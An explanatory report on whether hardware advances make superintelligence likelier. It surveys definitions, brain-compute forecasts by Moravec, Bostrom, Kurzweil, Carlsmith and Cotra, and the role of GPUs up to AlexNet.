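# Whether hardware advances for neural computation make superintelligence more likely

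## What superintelligence means and how hardware could bring it closer

A superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, a definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Most work towards such a system now uses neural networks, programs loosely modelled on the brain, which run on chips specialised for their arithmetic. Engineers also build other devices for neural computation. Some imitate neurons in silicon, others compute with light or superconducting currents, and a few contain living brain cells. Companies and news outlets often present these devices as steps towards general intelligence or superintelligence. A faster or more efficient chip can clearly help AI progress, but it is harder to say how much any particular chip should change expectations about superintelligence.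 The answer depends first on what counts as superintelligence.

### From the ultraintelligent machine to superintelligence

The idea of superintelligence is older than the word. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though most writers date it to 1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again, and he called the outcome an "intelligence explosion". For this argument to work, a machine would only have to surpass people at designing machines, not at every intellectual activity as Good's definition requires.

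Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defines superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms even the most gifted people in nearly every field, from social skills and wisdom to creative work in science. He deliberately leaves the hardware open. A digital computer, a network of computers or a dish of cultured cortical tissue would all qualify if they performed well enough. Companies and the scientific community would not qualify because, although they do things that no individual can, they perform far worse than a single brain in many fields, such as real-time conversation.

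The breadth requirement excludes many famous machines. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), rules out AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because each is superhuman in only one domain. The report also sets a much higher standard than Bostrom's, which is the best individual brain. Under its definition, a superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and would need perhaps a tenth of the time.

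Raw speed is harder to classify, and it matters a good deal for hardware. In 1998 Bostrom used the term "weak superintelligence" for an intellect with about the same abilities as a human brain but much greater speed. His 2014 book distinguishes speed superintelligence from collective superintelligence, which consists of many smaller intellects working together, and quality superintelligence, which can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter on these types, cites the book's figure that electronic components are about ten million times faster than neurons. So once a machine thinks as well as a person, better chips alone could make it superintelligent in the weak sense. They would not do the same for a machine below that level. For example, running a chess program a thousand times faster would improve its chess but would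 not enable it to read a contract.

### General intelligence and how researchers grade it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a lower bar than superintelligence, is AI that matches people across the range of cognitive tasks. Researchers have not agreed on a single test for it. Genewein and colleagues use the term for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

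The best-known grading scheme is "Levels of AGI", which Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023. It rates a system's performance separately from its generality. According to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), an "emerging" system matches an unskilled person, a "competent" one reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" the 90th, and a "virtuoso" the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. AlphaGo counts as a narrow "virtuoso" system. The general systems of 2024 reached only the "emerging" level.

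The scheme allows only two grades of generality, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel proposed five instead, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the scheme for making generality explicit but finds that the step from percentiles to levels still needs a fuller specification. Without one, two careful judges could assign the same system to different levels.

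Hendrycks and colleagues tried to replace such judgement with a score. They took ten broad abilities from a long-established theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory, visual processing and speed, and made each worth 10 points out of 100. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, though OpenAI has since replaced both models. Between the two, mathematics rose from 4 points to 10 and on-the-spot reasoning from 0 to 7, while the storage of new long-term memories stayed at 0 and speed stayed at 3.

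A faster chip could directly raise only that last component, by at most 7 points. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's follow-up to the levels, compares a system with a representative sample of adults on ten mental faculties. It recommends measuring response speed as well but does not count it as a faculty, partly because speed depends on hardware and network connections. Apart from those 7 points, a new device can improve results under either scheme only indirectly, by making possible a network that reasons or remembers better.

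One good test result also doesn't establish general capability. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that benchmarks measure skill, and that developers can increase skill with enough training data without producing any general ability to reason. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) discusses this point. It applies especially to experimental chips, which their makers usually demonstrate on one or two small tasks.

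In the United States the word recently gained another meaning. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence". *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one for now. The existing statute covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set, including spam filters. The order also set a 60-day deadline for a proposed new definition, which only Congress could enact.

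Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both "AI" and "super intelligence" on the websites of the State and Energy departments, and reports that California's governor has told state agencies to keep using "AI". *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump said the Securities and Exchange Commission will make the new term mandatory. If it does, the term will appear in chipmakers' financial filings. When the Department of Energy now announces awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", it means AI for science. From here on, this report uses "superintelligence" in Bostrom's sense.

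### Neural networks and their arithmetic

A neural network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is an offset and f is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights and offsets are the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what it does. A layer of 1,000 units that each take 1,000 inputs has a million weights. One pass through it takes about two million operations, a multiplication and an addition for each weight. Nearly all of a neural network's computation consists of these operations, so a chip that multiplies large tables of numbers quickly is well suited to it.

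Training sets the network's parameters, which start out random. The network produces an answer for each example in a large batch, and a procedure called backpropagation works out which small change to each parameter would have made that answer less wrong. The training program averages these changes over the batch, applies them and moves on to the next batch. For a large language model, it may repeat this hundreds of thousands of times. Inference is the use of the finished network to turn inputs into outputs, with the parameters fixed.

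Researchers measure computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single multiplication or addition of two numbers. As a rule of thumb, a language model uses 2 FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or a piece of one) when it runs, and 6 when it trains, because working out the corrections takes about twice as much computation as producing the answer. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 190 years to do this, while ten thousand such chips in perfect coordination would need about a week.

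### What a different chip can change

The 190-year computation and the week-long one produce the same network. In the 1930s Alan Turing described a simple machine that can carry out any computation another machine of its kind can, given the right program and enough time and memory. Every general-purpose digital computer is equivalent to it in this sense. A new digital chip therefore changes the speed, cost and energy use of a computation, but not which computations are possible. Genewein and colleagues conclude that because engineers have an AI system's full description as code, the same AI can run on any sufficiently powerful digital computer.

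The argument also applies to people. *Re: Ultimate Potential of SI versus HI/>HI*, a 1998 post to a mailing list, points out that if a superintelligence is computable, human beings could in principle simulate it step by step with enough time and resources. In practice, this would be far too slow. A person doing one operation a second without sleep would need more than 6,000 years to produce one token from the 100-billion-parameter model above.

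Because ordinary processors are universal, a claim that some chip allows a kind of thinking they could never carry out is almost certainly wrong. But a new chip might turn a 6,000-year computation into a one-second computation, which would matter enormously. It is therefore useful to ask how many operations a new device performs per second, per dollar and per joule on networks that do something of interest.

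Analogue devices represent numbers as voltages, currents or light intensities, which vary continuously. Mathematicians have shown that an idealised network with infinitely precise numbers could compute things that no Turing machine can. But noise limits the precision of real devices, and a digital computer can imitate them to that precision. Analogue devices may still be more efficient, and Genewein and colleagues grant that analogue computation could in principle use less energy than digital.

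Quantum computers compute the same functions as ordinary ones, but for certain problems, such as finding the factors of very large numbers, they need far fewer steps than any known conventional method. A difference only in speed can therefore determine whether a problem is solvable in practice. The advantage seems to depend on special structure in the problem. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, one formal version of this idea, implies that on most inputs a conventional algorithm can approximate a quantum one while looking up only moderately more of the input. Genewein and colleagues list a computer-checked proof of the conjecture among recent AI achievements. Nobody has demonstrated a speed-up comparable to the one for factoring in training the large networks behind today's AI.

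All this assumes that a Turing machine can simulate any physical process with finite resources, which Genewein and colleagues describe as a widely accepted conjecture. The anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff and the physicist Roger Penrose have suggested that the brain relies on quantum effects inside its cells for high-level thought. Bostrom judged this implausible in 1998 and set it aside. If Hameroff and Penrose were right, a device's physical make-up could matter for intelligence in a way that speed and cost do not capture. A chip would still have to reproduce those particular quantum effects, and resembling a neuron in other respects would not help.

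### Four routes from hardware to capability

Hardware could most directly bring superintelligence closer by making methods that already work cheaper to train. Genewein and colleagues break the growth of AI's computing resources into three factors. Better hardware has multiplied the computing power a dollar buys by about 1.5 each year for six decades. Spending on that hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year over the last decade, and better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third each year. Multiplying the three factors gives 11.25, which Genewein and colleagues round down to a tenfold yearly gain in "effective compute". On a logarithmic scale, hardware accounts for about a sixth of the total. A device that made all of AI's arithmetic ten times cheaper would equal nearly six years of ordinary hardware progress, but only about one year of the combined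 trend.

How much the extra computation improves capability is a separate question. Researchers have fitted scaling laws to study it, and Genewein and colleagues leave a wide range of answers open. If each equal step in ability requires multiplying the compute by the same factor, even exponential growth in compute yields only steady progress.

Hardware can also make a neglected method practical. In 1998 Bostrom wrote that backpropagation worked well for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but scaled badly, and he looked instead to learning rules closer to the brain's. Backpropagation later trained the largest models in the world, once there was enough computing power to run it. This history supports the case for unusual chips, because it shows that a method can look hopeless mainly because the hardware is lacking. But even a well-informed observer can badly misjudge which method better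 hardware will make practical.

Because conventional chips are universal, researchers can partly check whether a new learning method is better than today's by simulating a small version of it on them, though slowly and expensively. The simulation can show whether the method learns more from the same data or does something other networks cannot. The case for a new chip is stronger if its advocates can point to such a result than if they expect the method to prove better only after someone builds the hardware at scale.

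The next route starts from a finished AI system. Faster chips speed it up, and cheaper chips let its owner run more copies. Bostrom noted that one AI could load another's weights and immediately perform as well, without repeating the training. Genewein and colleagues add that a digital system's memory can also be copied, so each new instance starts with the original's experience. They estimate that hardware and algorithms together reduce the cost of running a fixed AI workload at least fourfold each year. At a fourfold rate, a job that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Hardware improvements alone, which reduce the cost 1.5-fold each year, would bring it down only to about $88 million.

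Some novel devices lack digital machines' ability to copy a neural network perfectly. If a network's parameters are stored in the physical state of imperfect analogue parts, or in the connections between living cells, another device with different imperfections will not behave identically when given the same settings. Such hardware could save energy while giving up one of the main advantages machine intelligence has over biological intelligence.

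The last route is lower energy use. Where electricity supply limits what a data centre can do, halving the energy per operation doubles the number of operations it can run. The gain is smaller where something else is the bottleneck. If electricity makes up a tenth of the cost of a computation, a chip that used no power would cut the cost by only a tenth, and a higher purchase price could easily cancel that saving. Makers of brain-like chips tend to put energy per operation first, but it is hard to judge from that figure how much a chip would help without knowing what limits AI where the chip would be used.

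### Sooner, and whether that means likelier

The claim that a hardware advance brings superintelligence closer can mean that superintelligence will arrive sooner or that it is more likely to arrive at all. Suppose that existing methods on existing kinds of chip would produce superintelligence in 20 years, and a new device cuts this to 15. The device makes superintelligence within 18 years much more likely, but it doesn't change the probability that superintelligence ever arrives, because it would have arrived anyway.

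Many published estimates give the probability of superintelligence by a particular date, so they depend on how quickly it could be developed. In a 2008 postscript, Bostrom put the probability of superintelligence being developed by 2033 at less than 50%. Faster hardware could raise that probability even if it doesn't affect whether superintelligence is ever developed.

Reaching superintelligence sooner also makes it more likely to be reached at all if something might stop the work first. If each year carries a 2% chance of an event that ends AI development for good, such as a lasting ban or a catastrophic war, the chance of getting through 20 years without one is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. For 15 years, it is about 74%. In this example, the faster chip raises the eventual probability by 7 percentage points because it leaves less time for such an event to happen. If the yearly risk were zero, the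 chip would have no effect on the eventual probability.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed such a stop, a US ban on superintelligence, as Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported. Bostrom foresaw strong political opposition as early as 1998, but thought that profit, curiosity and military rivalry might well defeat any collective ban. On that view, most hardware advances affect when superintelligence arrives and have little effect on whether it does.

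Hardware can also make superintelligence more likely by removing a limit on what AI can achieve. Spending cannot grow 2.5 times a year forever. If it levels off before known methods reach superintelligence, whether they ever do will depend on how much computing power each dollar or joule provides. Hardware would also be decisive if known methods could not reach superintelligence at any scale but a method that required new hardware could. In either case, a hardware breakthrough would matter far more than one that saves five years. But both cases depend on a claim about the limits of present AI, which testing the chip alone cannot establish.

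### When a result counts as evidence

A result is evidence that superintelligence is near only if the result is more likely when superintelligence is near than when it is not. This follows from Bayes' theorem, by which the odds after seeing the result equal the odds before, multiplied by the ratio of those two probabilities. Good, who worked in this Bayesian tradition, did not believe in God but still gave God's existence a small positive probability, according to Gizmodo, because no amount of data could change a probability of exactly zero.

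An example with invented numbers shows how to apply the rule to hardware news. Suppose someone starts with a 20% probability that superintelligence will arrive within 20 years, or odds of 1 to 4. A laboratory then announces that its new device can recognise handwritten digits. Laboratories would almost certainly produce such a device either way, say with a probability of 95% if superintelligence is near and 90% if it is not. The ratio is about 1.06, so the 20% becomes 21%. Suppose instead that a company trains a model as good as the best available, on an entirely new kind of chip, at a tenth of the usual cost. If that is three times as probable when superintelligence is near as when it is not, the 20% becomes 43%.

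The digit recogniser is the weaker evidence of the two, though it may be the better piece of physics. People have been building small working demonstrations of new neural hardware for decades, in good and bad years for AI, so another one is little evidence of whether superintelligence is coming. Anyone who would not have lowered their estimate if the device had failed has no reason to raise it because the device worked.

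Evidence should also change a forecast only if it differs from what the forecaster expected. A forecaster who extrapolates the trend that Genewein and colleagues describe already expects a dollar to buy 50 percent more computing power next year. A chip that delivers exactly that gain gives the forecaster almost no reason to revise the predicted date of superintelligence, but several years without any gain would be a good reason to push it back.

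## Forecasts that dated machine intelligence by the computing power of the brain

Forecasters need to know roughly how much computing machine intelligence requires before they can estimate how much sooner a better chip would bring it. Since the 1970s, several have based that figure on the human brain, which achieves human intelligence with a finite amount of computation. Because computers grow more powerful per dollar every year, a forecaster can estimate when one will match the brain's computing power and predict that machines will match people soon afterwards. The prediction also needs some reason to expect the software to be ready when the hardware is.

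### Moravec's retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known early estimate. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot-vision programs already did a similar job. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each signals an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, about ten times a second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, which gives:

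10⁶ detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so Moravec estimated the whole brain's computing power at 10¹⁴ instructions per second. He expected cheap computers to reach this speed in the 2020s.

Moravec checked his figure for the brain against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the work of a general-purpose computer running at 3 × 10¹² instructions per second. That is a thirtieth of Moravec's figure, and he thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But Moravec had no separate measurement of that fraction. If it were one in 300, the same match would support an estimate ten times higher.

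Moravec's figure had already risen twice. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that in the early 1970s he compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and got 10¹². In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by the number of neurons and got 10¹³. He later scaled by volume instead, because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones, and got 10¹⁴. His expected date moved from the mid-1980s to about 2030, more because of a lack of funding than because of the higher figure. He had based the first date on a project the scale of the Apollo programme. Nobody funded one, so he had to wait until an ordinary computer was powerful enough.

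Moravec expected the software to follow because he thought hardware set the pace of AI research. From 1960 to 1990 computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful, but AI researchers' budgets shrank as fast as computer prices did, and their programs still ran at about a million instructions per second. By 1998 researchers had 500 times as much computing power, and programs were starting to read print, recognise speech and drive cars. Moravec's adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought instead that existing computers were powerful enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs.

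### Counting the signals between neurons

Bostrom used Moravec's 10¹⁴ as a lower bound in 1998. For an upper bound he assumed that a computer would have to simulate every neuron, and counted the signals that cross synapses, the connections between neurons:

10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals per second × 5 bits ≈ 10¹⁷ operations per second

The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. If speeds doubled every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach the lower bound for the brain's computing power between 2004 and 2008 and the upper bound between 2015 and 2024. Bostrom allowed up to another decade before AI researchers had exclusive use of such machines. He offered "a wild guess" that by about 2012 neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough to guide the design of the software.

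The two bounds differ by a factor of a thousand, but the dates differ by only 11 to 16 years, because ten doublings multiply computing power by about a thousand. Exponential growth therefore makes the forecast date fairly insensitive to errors in estimates of the brain's computing power. It also limits how far any single hardware improvement can bring that date forward.

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to inventor Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, estimates that simulating what each brain region does would take 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and that simulating every neuron and connection in detail would take 10¹⁹. Kurzweil used the lower figure to predict that $1,000 would buy one brain's worth of computing around 2023. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), he gave a figure of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second and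 a date of about 2020.

Kurzweil called this processing power "necessary but not sufficient". He expected researchers to get the software by reverse-engineering the brain, largely by 2029, because brain scanning and brain models were improving exponentially. AI Impacts' review *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* objects that he never measured this progress in years or compared it with the hardware trend. The software might be improving quickly and still arrive decades after the hardware. In a Science Friday interview about his 2024 book, Kurzweil said he had expected human abilities to require about a trillion calculations per second, and again gave 2029 as the date. A trillion is a ten-thousandth of his 2005 figure, so the date can't depend much on either figure.

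### Carlsmith's range and why the estimates differ

The most thorough estimate comes from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), he estimated how many FLOP per second would be enough to do any cognitive task a brain can do. That number could be far lower than the number the brain performs, because a better design might do the same tasks with less computation.

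Carlsmith gave most weight to an estimate based on counting spikes, the electrical pulses that neurons send one another. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and an average neuron fires between once a second and once every ten seconds, so synapses receive a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes each second. If modeling the effect of each spike takes 1 to 100 FLOP, modeling them all takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Carlsmith thought this range would probably also cover learning and the processes that determine when neurons fire, though he was much less sure about learning.

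He also scaled up from an image-recognition network that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP per second to label ten pictures a second. This gave 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second for the whole brain, but the estimate relied on what he called "very made-up" guesses about how much of the visual system does comparable work. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough, and gave a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed.

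| Estimate | Method | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, early 1970s | Switching operations | 10¹² |
| Moravec, 1980s | Retina, scaled by neuron count | 10¹³ |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled by volume | 10¹⁴ |
| Bostrom, 1998 (upper bound) | Signals across synapses | 10¹⁷ |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Function of each brain region | 10¹⁶ |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Detail of every neuron and connection | 10¹⁹ |
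| Carlsmith, 2020 | Mainly spikes across synapses | 10¹⁵ (range 10¹³ to 10¹⁷) |

Some of the spread comes from disagreement about biology. Bostrom assumed 100 signals a second at each synapse, which is 100 to 1,000 times Carlsmith's rate. More of it comes from disagreement about how much detail a model must include. Kurzweil's detailed simulation uses 1,000 calculations per signal, while Carlsmith allowed at most 100 FLOP per signal.

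Even estimates that start from the retina are uncertain. Besides detecting edges and movement, the retina anticipates motion and adapts to changes in light. Neural networks that predict its output more fully need perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for the retina alone, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Carlsmith was very unsure of these numbers, and suspected that the networks use more computation than the job requires. The multiplier from retina to brain ranges from 10³ to 10⁶, depending on whether one compares volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Better measurements could settle the firing rates. But finding out which details a model can leave out would probably require building one without them that still thinks as well as a person.

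### From running a brain to training one

All these figures are for running a finished mind, and training one takes far more computation. One image classifier that Carlsmith cites uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture but took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as many, to train. His colleague Ajeya Cotra therefore used the brain to estimate training compute in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). She used that estimate to forecast when a developer could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This definition is based on impact, so it doesn't exactly match AGI or superintelligence.

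Cotra did not settle on one figure. She made six guesses, or anchors, about how the brain might indicate the training compute required with the methods of 2020, and weighted each by how plausible she found it. The research group Epoch AI summarises them:

| Anchor | What it assumes training must match | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
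| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback within minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same brain-sized network with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same network with feedback after weeks or years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
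| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low. The "horizon" is the amount of experience a model needs before its trainers can tell whether a small change made it better or worse. It is an instant for predicting the next word, but might be months for running a business. Cotra considered horizons from one second to a billion seconds and called the horizon her largest source of uncertainty.

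The lifetime anchor is the closest to the older forecasts. A brain that needs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would use about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first 32 years, or about a billion seconds. Cotra's median is 10,000 times higher, partly because engineers' designs are usually less efficient than nature's.

Cotra then estimated how much training compute a developer could afford each year. She assumed that the price of computing would halve about every 2.5 years, and that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. She also assumed that after 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of the richest country's GDP. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of her distribution that lies below the affordable amount. This came to about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

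### How much a tenfold gain changes the forecast

Cotra's method shows how a one-time hardware improvement would change a forecast. Suppose usable compute, meaning the training compute a developer can afford, adjusted for better algorithms, grows fourfold a year, and a new chip then multiplies it by ten at once. Ordinary growth would have taken log 10 ÷ log 4, or about 1.7 years, to do the same. The developer therefore reaches any threshold not yet passed about 1.7 years sooner, whether it is 10²⁸ or 10⁴⁰ FLOP.

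Now suppose a forecaster doesn't know the threshold and spreads belief evenly over the ten orders of magnitude from 10²⁶ to 10³⁶ FLOP, so each gets 10% of the probability. If usable compute without the new chip would be 10²⁹ FLOP in some future year, the chance that it is enough by then is 30%. With the chip, it would be 10³⁰ FLOP, and the chance would be 40%. Without the chip, the forecast would reach 40% about 1.7 years later, so the ten percentage points and the 1.7 years are two measures of the same gain.

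The same chip saves less time when compute grows faster, but it would still add ten points at any date when usable compute is within the range. A twofold gain saves six months at fourfold annual growth and adds three points. A device that raised the growth rate itself from fourfold to fivefold a year would bring forward a threshold at 100,000 times current compute by about a year, and one at ten billion times current compute by over two years.

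These numbers assume that the whole training run gets ten times more computation per dollar. A chip that only runs finished models would not provide that gain, and neither would one that speeds up only a small part of training. The forecasting model also treats every device as a cheaper source of the same operations. Epoch AI notes that Cotra left out new paradigms such as optical computing. A device that made a different, better way of learning practical would lower the threshold, by an amount that could not be inferred from its speed.

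### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). The essay is a dialogue with earlier forecasters and opens with an imaginary Moravec in 1988, who predicts human-level AI for about 2010. Yudkowsky argued that the brain's computing power is almost no help in predicting when such AI will arrive, because the computation required depends on what researchers know. Evolution found the brain's design, and nobody can yet copy it. A good enough idea could cut the required computation by many orders of magnitude, and forecasters cannot predict when someone will have it.

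Cotra's model accounts for better ideas by lowering the computing power required every few years as algorithms improve. She and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether such progress is steady enough to extrapolate. Yudkowsky also thought her dates were too late, because if existing methods would succeed only in the 2050s, he expected the many people looking for better methods to find them before then.

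Defenders replied that the year in which training one giant model becomes affordable is a soft upper bound on when transformative AI arrives, not a predicted date, because such training is a brute-force approach. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, argued on the blog Cold Takes that some of the report's lessons need few of its assumptions. For example, AI models would probably reach a size comparable to the human brain's for the first time within a decade or so. Yudkowsky had anticipated the upper-bound reply. He argued that if nobody knows how to build such a system, it can also take more computing power than the biological figure, in which case the bound fails.

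In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander finds that progress since 2020 has been smooth and measurable, as Cotra assumed, without the upheaval in methods that Yudkowsky expected. But Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's dates were too late, because existing methods improved faster than she had forecast.

### How the forecasts compare with the record

Forecasters predicted hardware progress well. Bostrom's postscript from 2005 reports that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, within the period in which he had predicted computers would reach his lower bound. By 2020 Japan's Fugaku supercomputer performed about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, which is above his upper bound. Nvidia's V100, a single $10,000 graphics processor from 2017, reached Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴, and the company's H100 reached about 10¹⁵, Carlsmith's best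 guess, in 2022. The figures for both chips are peak speeds in the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks use.

Moravec's price forecast also held up well. In the Science Friday interview, Kurzweil put the latest hardware at 135 billion calculations per second per dollar, or 1.35 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000. This slightly exceeds Moravec's figure in the decade he predicted, but it is only about 1/75 of what Kurzweil himself had forecast for 2023.

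Human-level AI did not follow soon after the first of these machines. Bostrom saw no major breakthrough in general AI in 2005, when Blue Gene/L passed his lower bound, or by 2008. One reason may be the demands of training. OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. A single V100 at full speed would have needed about 32 years for this, as long as the upbringing in Cotra's lifetime anchor, and GPT-3 was still far less capable than a 32-year-old. Developers needed thousands of such chips working together, huge amounts of text, and methods that could learn from it.

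Matching a brain also takes memory, not just speed. Moravec put the brain's memory at 10¹⁴ bytes, about one for each synapse, while a V100 holds at most 32 gigabytes, roughly a three-thousandth of that. Carlsmith describes a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who lacked the memory to store the strengths of all the synapses, so his program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. Advertising a machine by its number of neurons can obscure similar gaps, because the count leaves out what the neurons have learned.

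The simplest version of the argument fails even when it uses training compute. Google's PaLM, a language model from 2022, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, more than twice what a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would use by age 32, but it did not transform the world as the Industrial Revolution did. Either Carlsmith's figure for the brain is too low, or training in 2022 used computation much less efficiently than a child does. Cotra had expected training to be less efficient, which is partly why she gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5%.

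Alexander reports that her own forecast was close on both the price of computing and the willingness to spend, but assumed algorithms would become only about 1.3 times as efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 3. She had taken her rate mainly from one study of image classifiers, and wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. When the analyst John Crox put measured growth rates into a later version of the model, the predicted date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. Over ten years, the difference between 1.3 and 3 multiplies usable compute by more than 4,000, compared with the factor of ten from the better chip in the example.

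## Graphics processors and the growth of today's AI

Graphics processors, or GPUs, are the clearest example of hardware that raised AI's general capability. Engineers designed them to draw images for films and video games, but researchers began using them for neural networks in the 2000s. Nearly all leading AI models now run on GPUs or on chips built for the same arithmetic. Analysts have tracked the prices, speeds and sales of these chips closely enough to estimate how much of AI's progress came from better chips and how much from bigger budgets and better methods.

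### Why GPUs suit neural networks

Most of a neural network's computation is matrix multiplication, which combines two tables of numbers into a third. To get one entry of the result, a chip multiplies each number in a row of the first table by the matching number in a column of the second, then adds up the products. The chip designer Reiner Pope, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, describes matrix multiplication as a single step, multiply and accumulate, repeated inside three nested loops. No entry in the result depends on any other, so a chip with enough arithmetic units could compute them all at once.

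An ordinary processor (CPU) has a small number of powerful cores that can each work through any sequence of instructions quickly. A GPU has thousands of simple arithmetic units that apply the same instruction to different numbers, because games need the same calculation for millions of pixels. Matrix multiplication also repeats the same calculation on many different numbers.

Matrix multiplication makes good use of memory. Multiplying two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers takes two billion operations on two million inputs, so a chip can use each number a thousand times. This advantage mostly disappears when a trained language model answers a single user. The model writes one token at a time and uses each weight once per token, so the chip spends more time fetching weights than multiplying them. Operations per second are therefore a poor guide to how fast a chip runs a chatbot. According to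 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* series, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Chips more specialised than GPUs can be more efficient. According to slides from Stanford's computing course CS149 (2025), a GPU is about 10 times as efficient as a CPU, Google's TPU about 20 times, and a circuit fixed for one task 100 to 1,000 times. But a fixed circuit cannot be reprogrammed, and designing one costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

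### AlexNet

The turning point came in 2012 at the ImageNet competition, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network with about 60 million parameters, now known as AlexNet. *ImageNet Classification with Deep CNNs* reports that training took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580s, which were ordinary gaming cards. The right category was missing from AlexNet's five best guesses for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which relied on hand-designed image features. The Toronto team reached 15.3% by averaging the answers of seven networks, but a single network had an error rate of about 18%.

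Besides GPUs, the team used ImageNet's 1.2 million labelled training images, which had been available for only a few years, and several recent techniques that made deep networks easier to train. *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), by the computer scientist Sara Hooker, gives an example that better isolates the effect of hardware. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another group did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

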